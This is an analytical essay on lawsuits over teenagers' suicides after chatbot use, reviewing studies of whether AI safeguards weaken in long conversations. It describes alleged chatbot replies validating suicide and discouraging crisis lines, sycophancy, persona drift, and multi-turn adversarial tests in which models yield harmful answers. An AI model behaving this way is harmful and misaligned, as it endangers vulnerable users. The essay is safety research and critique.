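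On 30 March, at about 2:10 a.m., he asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life. According to Khaberni's *عائلة لبنانية تقاضي OPEN AI*, a Jordanian news report that cites the lawsuit, a reply six minutes later presented suicide as a kind of freedom. If the quotation is accurate and answers that question, it was about as harmful as a reply can be, and the length of the conversation would not excuse it. But chatbots usually answer in seconds, so the six-minute gap suggests that other messages came in between. Those messages might include an earlier reply to his question that was better or worse.

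Mathias died 23 days later. His parents say that ChatGPT helped him that night to schedule an Instagram post that would appear after his death. As with Sewell's last message, the request could have looked ordinary without the earlier conversation. How badly ChatGPT failed depends on what the post said and what was in the model's input.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT led him or followed him. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that the chatbot took him into these discussions "unprompted", but he had brought up Stoicism himself and was reading about it. His father's claim is narrower and easier to believe. He told the news site Al Arabiya, in remarks that Khaberni carried, that ChatGPT kept raising new philosophical questions of its own accord. Two of the thinkers his father names, Albert Camus and Arthur Schopenhauer, wrote about suicide, so a student could reach the topic through them without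 disclosing anything about himself. This also makes the "first mention" hard to find, because a question about Camus might be schoolwork at one point and a veiled admission a few months later.

The evidence on how much he used ChatGPT is also mixed. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months and no long nights online, but the family says a police investigation named prolonged exposure to personalised philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. Both may be right, since a few conversations can each be long. The police finding is known from the family's statement, and no court has examined it.

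By 2026 Mathias should have had more protection than Adam or Amaurie. GPT-5 had become the default model, and OpenAI had announced trained reviewers who could alert the parents of teenagers. Those alerts went to parents who had linked their accounts, and the published accounts do not say whether the Habibs had. The Habibs complain that ChatGPT "never" warned them, but the system may have worked as designed and covered too few families. LBCI's English report, published two days after the filing, includes no reply from OpenAI.

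### Sorting the four cases

The table classifies each case by how the chatbot's replies to talk of suicide allegedly changed over time.

| Teenager | Product | Length of use | Replies to talk of suicide | Strength of the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III | Character.AI | about 10 months | Poor from the start | Complaint and screenshots |
| Juliana Peralta | Character.AI | under 3 months | Poor from the start, though sympathetic | Two newsrooms read about 300 pages |
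| Amaurie Lacey | ChatGPT | "weeks" of dependence | Not known | Lawyers' summary and press reports |
| Mathias Habib | ChatGPT | nearly 3 years, about 3 months on philosophy | Not known at first, allegedly harmful by 30 March | Family's statements and lawsuit |

No case belongs under "sound at first and worse later". Sewell's is the less certain classification of the two Character.AI cases, because the press accounts do not date the alleged replies and a better reply might have come earlier. The classification rests mainly on the absence of any fixed crisis message, which meant that the response to his first disclosure of suicidal thoughts depended on what the character happened to generate.

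Juliana's case shows that a chatbot's safeguards can fail without a long history of conversation. She used the app for less time than Adam spent talking to ChatGPT about suicide. In the Post's account, Hero responded to her feeling left out and to her saying she meant to die in the same tone, which was inadequate once she said she meant to die.

### Why a companion may have had no safeguard to lose

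A safeguard can erode only if it works at least some of the time at first. For example, using invented figures, if an assistant fails to refer a suicidal user to help in 5% of its early replies and in 30% of its replies several hundred turns later, its safeguard has eroded. If a companion character leaves out the referral 95% of the time in its first week, its failure rate can rise by only five percentage points, and even a large test might not detect the change.

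At that rate, accumulated exposure also hardly matters, because this character would probably fail the first time a user confided in it. A developer could shorten every conversation and still leave most of the problem in place, so it would first have to build the missing response.

Some companion chatbot behaviour can still get worse as a conversation goes on. Hero advised Juliana to talk to people and see a therapist, and it might in principle have given this advice less often or less firmly as the chat continued, but the Post does not report that it did. The evidence better supports the criticism that even Hero's good advice fell short of a crisis response.

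Role-play also makes it harder to tell when a crisis has begun. Sewell and Juliana both repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in their journals. Police investigating Juliana's death thought this referred to a belief, found in some online forums, that people can move their consciousness into another reality. Her parents say she talked about the idea with Hero, and Tech Justice Law says the character Sewell talked to steered him toward it. They could have come across the idea without a chatbot. But a character who lives in a fictional world can't easily tell a child that the world isn't real, because that would contradict its role.

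### What the adult cases add

Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died. His parents' lawsuit, filed the same day as the Laceys', alleges that his mental illness and suicide followed ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' newsletter *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Tech Justice Law says that ChatGPT encouraged him and then gave him instructions up to the moment of his death. If so, stronger rules for minors would not have protected him.

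The clearest description of good replies turning bad also concerns an adult. *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Alice Carrier, a web developer from Montreal, began using ChatGPT for technical problems in 2023 and started talking to it about suicide the following year. It allegedly directed her to emergency services at first, but later validated her suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from calling crisis lines. Her mother's lawsuit attributes the change to updates that made the chatbot sound more human. Anyone who uses ChatGPT for two years builds up a longer history and also gets new versions of the model, so this case alone can't separate the effect of a long history from the effect of the updates. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an older version that is no longer available.

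### How far a handful of lawsuits can go

The similarities between the cases partly reflect who wrote them up. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that specialises in suits against technology companies, represents the families of all four teenagers and of Zane Shamblin. Tech Justice Law uses the same wording about GPT-4o's design in its summaries of the Lacey and Shamblin cases. Its page on Amaurie says that "Hannah's case" joined the coordinated proceeding, apparently left over from the case of another plaintiff, Hannah Madden. Tech Justice Law also helped to file the Raine lawsuit, so the overlap between that case and the others isn't independent evidence either. The Superior Court of California (2026) grouped the Lacey and Shamblin suits with others to manage related claims, and did not find that the claims were true.

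The lawyers also do not need to prove that safeguards eroded during a conversation. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, which could succeed whether the chatbot was unsafe from its first reply or became unsafe later. Lawyers therefore have little reason to publish how many turns came before a harmful message, although a study of long conversations would need that number most.

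Lawsuits also select for the worst outcomes. A teenager who mentioned suicide to a chatbot, got a crisis line number and called it would not appear in court. By June 2026 Carrier's lawyers counted 18 similar suits from families in the California proceeding, while OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures can't be combined into a failure rate, because the suits cover several years and include only the cases that lawyers accepted.

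Some cases may also never come to light. Montoya did not learn what Juliana had written until almost two years after her death, when she found her daughter's old social media posts and contacted a lawyer. The Habibs began to suspect ChatGPT because of an Instagram post that appeared after Mathias died. Other families may never have looked at the chats, or may have lost access to them. Alsumaria's *دعوى قضائية.. عائلة لبنانية تتهم ChatGPT بالمساهمة في وفاة ابنها*, an Iraqi broadcaster's report on the Habib suit, cautions that establishing any link between the conversations and the death requires the complete records. For the two ChatGPT cases, the most useful part of those records would be the first conversation in which each boy mentioned suicide.

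## How much do safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer?

No published test shows how GPT-4o's replies to a suicidal user change over a long conversation. Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey both used GPT-4o, so it is unknown how much its safeguards weakened in their chats, if at all. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations. Researchers have measured steep declines in other models' safeguards, mostly on other subjects and with a simulated user trying to extract a harmful answer. The safeguards of a few of the strongest models barely declined.

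### What OpenAI admitted

In a statement published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said the safeguards "can sometimes" be less reliable in long conversations, and that a chatbot that first pointed to a hotline "might eventually" give an answer that goes against them. This hedged wording doesn't indicate how often the safeguards fail in long conversations.

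OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation has to be before its safeguards weaken. In its example, the bad answer comes "after many messages over a long period of time", which combines the number of messages with the number of days. The difference matters because messages sent in one evening are probably all in the model's input, while those from months of separate chats mostly aren't. Adam Raine's use was long in both senses, so the example doesn't show which one OpenAI had found to be a problem.

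The company also didn't say which model it meant. It had made GPT-5 the default that same month, so the weakness could have been in GPT-4o, GPT-5 or both. The statement's only figure for the quality of ChatGPT's replies is that GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. It gives no starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 40% to just under 30%, or from 0.4% to just under 0.3%. The figure also doesn't measure whether replies get worse as a conversation gets longer.

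OpenAI also did not say when it discovered the problem, only that it had "learned over time". The Raines' lawyers argue in the *First Amended Complaint* that the company must have found it either in testing before GPT-4o's release or in the months afterwards, and that it kept quiet in both cases. They overstate OpenAI's position when they write that it acknowledged long conversations as the way people actually use ChatGPT, because the company described short exchanges as the common ones. That may well be true of most users, but it doesn't reduce the risk to someone who sends 300 messages a day.

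### GPT-4o's two scores

In August 2025 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5, a report on the tests it ran on the new model. According to the complaint, the card lists GPT-4o's score for self-harm instructions as 100% on single prompts and 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" by testing GPT-4o on one-off prompts.

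The scores themselves are sound, and OpenAI published the same ones that month in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its report on two models whose weights anyone can download. The table below gives the share of replies that avoided unsafe content, as graded by another language model using OpenAI's policies. "Intent" covers users who express a wish to harm themselves, and "instructions" covers requests for information on how to do it.

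| Model | Standard test, both kinds together | Harder conversations, intent | Harder conversations, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

The drop from 100% to 73.5% is nevertheless a poor measure of how much safeguards weaken with length, because the conversations in the second test are both longer and harder. OpenAI describes them as "highly multi-turn" but also as "less straightforward", and says it designed the set to be more challenging and expected lower scores. In its later card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes the set as representative of challenging examples from real use. A model will do worse on conversations chosen for their difficulty even when they are short, so the 26.5-point drop could come from the harder material, the extra length,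 or both.

Other rows in the same card suggest that the subject of the conversation matters a good deal. GPT-4o's score fell by about 6 points for sexual content involving minors and by 41 points for non-violent crime. If length alone caused the drops, they should be more alike, though conversations may be longer in some categories than in others.

OpenAI notes in its card for GPT-5.4 that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so GPT-4o's score of 73.5% doesn't mean that it gave an unsafe answer to a quarter of the people who asked it about self-harm.

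In the table, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to requests for instructions 26.5% of the time, against 9% to 10% for the other three models. All four models faced the same hard conversations, so neither length nor difficulty can explain the gaps between them. The older test did not show this difference, because all four scored above 98% on it. The lawyers are therefore right that the older test was falsely reassuring, but their two numbers don't show that GPT-4o got worse as a conversation went on.

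### What a single question can measure

RAND's study, published the same day as OpenAI's statement, asked each question on its own, so it could not have detected safeguards weakening over a conversation. HealthDay (2025) reports that Ryan McBain and his colleagues used 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers. The repetition shows how much a chatbot's answer varies by chance.

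ChatGPT directly answered questions at the second-highest level of risk 78% of the time in RAND's study, 404 Media reported. A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, since a student or a worried parent might ask some of the same questions. RAND's team checked whether the chatbot answered the question, while the grader in OpenAI's standard test checked whether a reply broke the company's policy. RAND's test was stricter in this respect, which probably explains how ChatGPT could do so badly on it while GPT-4o got a perfect score on OpenAI's.

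RAND's figure is still relevant here, because a safeguard that usually fails at the first question cannot weaken much as the conversation continues. McBain told 404 Media that Adam's experiences were consistent with the problems his team had found.

### Fifty-one replies under pressure

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), from Ontario Tech University, is the longest published test of how safety changes from reply to reply. The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, which they could run on their own machines. They gave each model one of two harmful requests, either for medical advice that should come from a clinician, such as doses, or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard, a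 classifier made by Meta, marked every reply as safe or unsafe.

They tested short and long conversations differently. For short ones, they had both sides write two versions of every message, which produced a tree of 2,048 possible conversations, and they repeated this ten times for each model and request. The number of conversations doubles with every message, so this method becomes unmanageable beyond 11 messages. For longer ones, they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request, to a depth of 101 messages. These counts include both sides' messages, so message 11 is the model's sixth reply and message 101 is its 51st.

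| Model | Request | 1st reply safe | 6th reply safe | 51st reply safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged across the six rows, the share of safe replies fell by about 47 points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only about 19 more over the next 45 replies. If these models are any guide, it is misleading to call the conversations in which safeguards weaken "long", because a user could reach the steepest part of the decline within a few minutes.

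It also means most of these conversations would probably contain an unsafe reply well before the 51st, so the later decline affects how many unsafe replies a user gets more than whether they get one.

Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages, to check whether the model's replies got worse simply because the user became better at asking. From roughly the 15th to the 20th reply onwards, the classifier rated about half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the rest of the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. The harmfulness of the latest message therefore can't by itself explain the decline, and something in the accumulated conversation probably contributed. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message that looks harmless, such as a request to continue, can still pursue the original aim. They also say that they haven't isolated length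 as the cause, since the number of turns, the user's pressure and the model's earlier concessions all grew together.

These numbers don't transfer directly to the teenagers' cases. The simulated user was hostile from the start and had one fixed goal, whereas a distressed person may want comfort, information and rescue in the same hour. There is some resemblance, because Adam Raine also returned to requests that ChatGPT had declined. The medical request is the closer comparison, since the right response is to refer the person to a professional. All three models ended lower on it than on weapons, but it is only one prompt. Salmani and Lewis withheld the prompts and conversations to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how sensibly the classifier judged them. They used no human judges, and they warn that a classifier scoring a whole conversation may be influenced by a hostile tone.

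The tests also left out the other safeguards that a deployed chatbot usually has around its model, such as the classifiers OpenAI described. These might have blocked some of the unsafe replies.

OpenAI's test and Salmani and Lewis's test both included gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI reported that the model avoided unsafe content in about 90% of the hard self-harm conversations in OpenAI's test. With Salmani and Lewis's hostile user, it was down to about half by its sixth reply. The tests differed in subject, user and judge, and any of these differences could account for the gap, so a percentage from one test is little help in predicting the result of another.

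### Three exchanges, and some models that held

Another frequently quoted decline comes from *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese. It tested 22 models on 2,345 conversations built around 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, each with three user messages and three replies. Two other language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score was about 9.5 for the first reply, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third.

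These conversations are much too short to count as long, and the requests changed as they went on. In the researchers' example, the user first asks a harmless academic question, then gives it a creative frame, and in the third message makes an openly harmful request. The first question is easy to answer safely, so a lower score on the third message would not by itself show that safeguards had eroded. To show that, the researchers would have needed to give the same models the third message as an opening question and compare the scores.

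While building the test, the researchers kept a harmful question only if at least two of five language models refused it when asked directly. Up to three of the five may therefore have answered some of these questions without any conversation beforehand, so part of the fall to 5.5 may come from questions the models would have answered anyway.

The differences between models are more informative than the median. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 9.0 throughout, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed between 8.0 and 9.0 and declined little even as the requests got worse. Several models specialised for medicine were below 4.0 by the third reply. Further training can contribute to these low scores. II-Medical-8B, a version of the general model Qwen3-8B trained further on medicine, averaged 4.5, compared with 5.6 for the original.

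So language models don't all weaken under escalating pressure, at least over three exchanges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test longer conversations, so their results don't show whether Claude and GPT-5 would have held up for 50 replies. They also didn't test GPT-4o, though its smaller relative GPT-4o-mini was one of the two judges. The judges agreed closely on which models were safer but only moderately on individual replies, so the rankings are more reliable than any single score.

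### Simulated users in distress

For years, researchers mostly simulated hostile users, who are easier to simulate than a suicidal 16-year-old. Some have now built simulated users with mental health problems.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of products, and it covers companion chatbots as well as assistants. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the safety research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the public versions of Character.AI, Replika, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In half of the conversations the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half they were planning suicide. GPT-5.4 then marked harmful behaviour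 in each reply, such as validating hopelessness or displacing other people in the user's life.

The companion apps averaged 15.1 of these marks per conversation, and the general assistants averaged 5.0. For teenagers with thoughts but no plan, the averages were 10.6 and 4.2. Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, with 1.4 marks per conversation, but nearly half of its conversations contained at least one.

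Liao and colleagues didn't compare early turns with late ones, so they didn't measure how much safeguards weaken during a conversation. But every conversation was the same length, so their results show what happens when only the seriousness of the crisis changes. GPT-5.5 did better with users who had a plan. The share of its conversations with five or more harmful marks fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful marks rose from 6 to 18.

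If the same users had moved from vague thoughts to planning over a long conversation, Grok's safeguards would have seemed to weaken and GPT-5.5's to recover, although length had nothing to do with either. In real conversations, and in most simulated ones, the user's state does change as the conversation gets longer. The researchers add that their judge may be more sensitive to explicit talk of a plan, which could exaggerate the rise for the worst products. That possibility makes GPT-5.5's improvement harder to dismiss.

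The companion apps rarely referred users to help, even in 2026. With users who had only suicidal thoughts, referral coverage was 5.4% for the companions and 82.9% for the assistants. The companions' replies still got worse with users who had a plan, so a chatbot with almost no crisis response can do further harm by encouraging the user.

Two other studies with simulated users followed conversations from turn to turn. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with a broad set of simulated vulnerable users. It found that many conversations became more concerning as they went on, at rates that depended on the user's vulnerability and what the user wanted. Clinicians judged the conversations broadly realistic, and their risk scores agreed strongly with those of the language model that did most of the scoring.

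This is the best evidence that conversations can worsen without a hostile user. It may not show that safeguards weaken, though, because a conversation can become more worrying when either the chatbot's replies or the simulated user deteriorates. The researchers also describe harm that builds up as the chatbot repeatedly agrees with whatever keeps the person unwell, even though each reply looks supportive. A test that rates each reply separately, as Salmani and Lewis's did, could rate all of those replies safe.

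The second study, *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), measured how many turns simulated patients could talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 before the chatbot broke a professional boundary, for example by promising complete confidentiality or agreeing to be the person's exclusive support. The study isn't specific to self-harm, but agreeing to be someone's exclusive support resembles what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Adam about being the one who saw him. The first failure came after 9.21 turns on average when the patients followed a fixed script, and sooner when they adapted their messages to probe the chatbot. Gemini lasted longest against the adapted messages, at 6.25 turns.

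An average like 9.21 turns to the first failure doesn't show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer or just have more chances to fail. If the chance of failure is the same *p* at every turn, the first failure comes on average at turn 1/*p*, so a constant chance of about 11% would give an average of about 9.2 turns with no weakening. Weakening would show up as a rise in the share of still-unbroken conversations that fail at each turn. For example, the safeguard has weakened if 5% of these conversations fail at turn 3 and 20% of those remaining fail at turn 12, but not if the share stays near 11%.

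*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a simulation of 2,160 scenarios based on reported cases, including Juliana Peralta's conversations with Hero. Researchers ran each scenario through four models, producing 157,054 exchanges, or about 18 per conversation. The length of each scenario depended on the number of clinical stages in the condition it portrayed, so later turns also tend to show later stages of illness. This makes it hard to tell whether length itself weakens safeguards. The researchers left out the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before the user types anything, so the results describe the underlying models and may differ from what a user of the finished product would see.

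### Separating length from content

A simple experiment would settle the matter. A tester would write a fixed set of messages from a suicidal user and send each one to the same model in three settings: as the first message of a new chat, after 200 turns about homework, and after 200 turns of growing despair. Comparing the first two settings would measure the effect of length, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of what the user and chatbot had already written to each other, which may well be larger.

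Liao and colleagues reviewed seven mental health tests for chatbots and found none that tracked a chatbot's behaviour cumulatively over extended conversations. They chose 20 turns for their own test because most conversations in pilot runs of 10 to 30 turns had settled by about the 15th. They leave growing dependence over longer conversations to future work. Later, before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests that simulate extended self-harm conversations.

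The cost of testing is a weak excuse for the gap. A tester would need roughly 2,400 conversations in each setting to detect a rise in unsafe replies from 1% to 2% by the usual statistical standards. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 for every pairing of model and request, using models they could run themselves. A rise that small would still matter to the heaviest users, since it would mean about six unsafe replies instead of three over 300 messages about suicide.

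## Why would safeguards weaken in a long conversation?

OpenAI has said that its safety training may degrade in long conversations, but has not explained why. Outside researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one probably applies. Some come from the model, which tends to agree with the user and, in emotional conversations, to move away from the character its developer trained. Others come from how the product handles old messages, memories and warning scores, which a company can change without any scientific discovery.

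### Safety training on short exchanges

In safety training, the model writes replies to test messages, human raters or another model score them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Salmani and Lewis, citing earlier research on these methods, write that most developers train on short, single-prompt examples of harmful requests and score each reply in isolation. A model trained this way has been trained on many dangerous first messages but few that come after 200 turns of friendly talk. A good reply late in a conversation therefore depends on whether the learned behaviour carries over.

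This would explain why models that refuse nearly every harmful opening request comply a few replies later. The explanation is hard for outside researchers to check because they would need to know how long the training conversations were, and OpenAI's August 2025 statement didn't include that.

The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's own *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which reports safer replies in long conversations after ChatGPT was trained to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation. If this kind of training helped, a lack of it was probably part of the problem. But OpenAI rewrote its policies for the model at the same time, so the training may not explain all of the improvement.

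### Earlier replies as a guide to later ones

A language model continues text in a way that fits what came before, including its own earlier replies. If ChatGPT has already answered two questions of the same kind, it is more likely to answer a third than if it had refused both and explained why. An affectionate exchange likewise makes another affectionate reply more likely, even when the user needs a firm one.

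Salmani and Lewis offer this to explain why the model's replies kept getting worse while their simulated user's messages became milder. They add that repeated requests may make the harmful goal more prominent, until the model's general training to be helpful outweighs its safety training. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. They could have done so by deleting the model's earlier concessions from the conversation and comparing the next reply.

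Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT gave him an answer and then, when he pressed, a more detailed one. This mechanism would produce that pattern within a single chat. It couldn't have carried a concession from one chat into the next, because until the day before he died, the only memory OpenAI had announced for ChatGPT consisted of short saved notes.

### Drift from the assistant's character

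Before safety training, a model can continue text in almost any voice. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful and careful assistant, but the other voices remain available. Researchers call a gradual move toward one of them "drift". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when Meta's LLaMA-2-70B chatted with itself. They attributed the fading of its assigned character to the model giving less weight to its opening instructions as the chat grew. Any safety rule that a company puts only in those instructions would fade in the same way.

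Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure drift inside a model. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internals anyone can examine. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word it processes. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as consultant, poet and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average across the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its trained character.

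For each of four subjects, other language models then played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 exchanges. All three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The simulated users were not trying to break the models' safeguards.

A model can take on another character without becoming harmful. In a separate test, the distance between a model's first reply and the assistant character correlated only moderately with how often the model then answered a harmful question (*r* between 0.39 and 0.52, or roughly 15% to 27% of the variation). Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant character were very rarely harmful.

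To find out whether drift causes harm or merely accompanies it, Lu and colleagues held Qwen and Llama in place, using a method they call activation capping. If *h* stands for the activations at some stage of the computation, *v* for the Assistant Axis and τ for a chosen minimum, capping replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along the axis. If that position is at or above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it back up to τ. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, and the models did no worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

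Lu and colleagues also staged a conversation in which a distressed user grew attached to Llama, and the model eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another conversation, Qwen without capping promised exclusive companionship to a user who was withdrawing from everyone else, much as ChatGPT allegedly presented itself to Adam as the one who saw him. These are single staged examples, and the researchers do not claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

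The same study also gives a reason to doubt that drift simply builds up with time. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore depended largely on the latest message, whatever its previous position. In one conversation, Qwen adopted a criminal persona and answered several unethical requests. A run of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back toward the assistant persona, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

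This evidence is somewhat at odds with Salmani and Lewis's idea that earlier concessions keep making a model's replies worse. But the two teams measured different things, and a user's latest message partly depends on the conversation before it. Under both accounts, a teenager whose messages grow darker over several weeks would get worse replies.

Drift could well explain the intimate replies Adam allegedly received in late March. It is a weaker explanation for the alleged factual answers of January, because practical questions tended to keep the models Lu and colleagues studied in their assistant character. Those answers look more like an ordinary failure of safety training, which can happen in a short conversation.

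### Agreement with the user

Developers often train models on people's ratings of replies, and raters tend to favour agreeable ones, so the model can learn to agree with users who are wrong. A longer conversation also gives it more of the user's opinions to agree with.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether real chat histories make models more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person telling each story to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong. They compared replies written with no history, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile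 that a model wrote from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

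Jain and colleagues also filled the input with conversations unrelated to the student. Sycophancy still rose by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. This is some of the clearest evidence that length alone can change a model's behaviour, although the Llama result is shaky because more than half of these conversations made that model produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude them.

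Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, on medical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. In some questions every answer offered was wrong, so the model should have chosen "none of the above" and kept to it. The researchers either showed all the wrong answers at once or suggested them one message at a time. On real cases from JAMA medical journals, GPT-4o kept to "none of the above" 50 percentage points less often when the suggestions came one at a time. Its rate of keeping to a correct answer fell by only 16.8 points.

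The simulated user in these tests only suggested another answer, without pleading or arguing. In a related test, models that switched from "none of the above" adopted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, so they weren't switching because the new answer was better.

GPT-4o was therefore much easier to talk out of declining every option than out of a correct answer. Refusing a suicidal user's dangerous request is similar, and in the exchange of 21 March ChatGPT allegedly stopped refusing after one more message. The comparison is loose because the tests were medical puzzles with only a few turns and no distressed user.

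OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But the admission was about an update that OpenAI released and withdrew in late April 2025, after Adam's death.

### Disclosures that drop out of the context window

How soon a chatbot loses access to an early disclosure of suicidal thoughts in a long chat depends on the size of its context window. The evidence is somewhat inconsistent on how large that window was for ChatGPT's paying users in early 2025.

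An early 2024 version of OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists context windows of 8,000 tokens for free accounts, 32,000 for Plus subscribers and 128,000 for large organisations. The Decoder reported around the same time that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the Plus figure. The complaint says Adam subscribed to Plus.

During Adam's heaviest use, the context window for GPT-4o on ChatGPT Plus was more likely 32,000 tokens than 128,000. OpenAI published the lower figure before that period, and its plan page still gave it afterwards, as a user named Alex_Duarte pointed out on 28 June in the OpenAI forum thread *We need bigger context windows in ChatGPT* (2025). Another user in the thread had complained that Plus still had only 32,000 tokens. A reply attributed to OpenAI's support staff put the limit for GPT-4o on Plus at 128,000, but they may have been quoting the limit for outside developers, since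 OpenAI's developer page *ChatGPT-4o* gives 128,000 for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user and ChatGPT exchange 650 messages in a day, the total that the family's lawyers give for Adam's busiest period. If each message averages 150 tokens, or about 110 words, the day comes to 97,500 tokens. A context window of 32,000 tokens would hold only the latest 213 messages, about a third of the day. If the messages were spread evenly from 8 a.m. to midnight, a disclosure made at 8 a.m. would drop out of the window by about 1:15 p.m. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold the whole day. This assumes the user stays in one chat, because opening a new one removes the earlier messages from the window at once.

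The family's lawyers write in the *First Amended Complaint* that by 21 March ChatGPT "had the full history" of Adam's suicidal thoughts. That is hard to reconcile with either window size, because at three dozen messages a day, each with a reply, he would have filled even the larger window in about 12 days.

Still, a lost disclosure is a poor explanation for the worst alleged replies, because ChatGPT allegedly stated Adam's intention itself on the last night. It would better explain missed warnings, such as when a chatbot answers an innocent-looking request hours after a confession.

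A larger context window would keep the early disclosure, but it would also keep the earlier concessions and affectionate tone, which may be what weakens the next reply.

### Memory that carries over closeness but not risk

If a chatbot's saved notes record a user's tastes but omit a crisis from the night before, the model can begin a new chat in a familiar tone with nothing in the notes to prompt caution.

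The evidence for the first half of this mechanism is fairly good. In three of the five models Jain and colleagues tested, a short memory profile raised sycophancy far more than the whole chat history did. They suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalise may matter more than the facts about the user. But they made these profiles with their own prompts, so ChatGPT's saved notes might have had a smaller or larger effect.

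The evidence for the second half comes from OpenAI, which has said that it steered memory away from sensitive information. In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. It keeps them only for a limited time and says they aren't meant for personalisation or long-term memory. OpenAI would have had little need for these notes if ordinary memory had already retained those warning signs.

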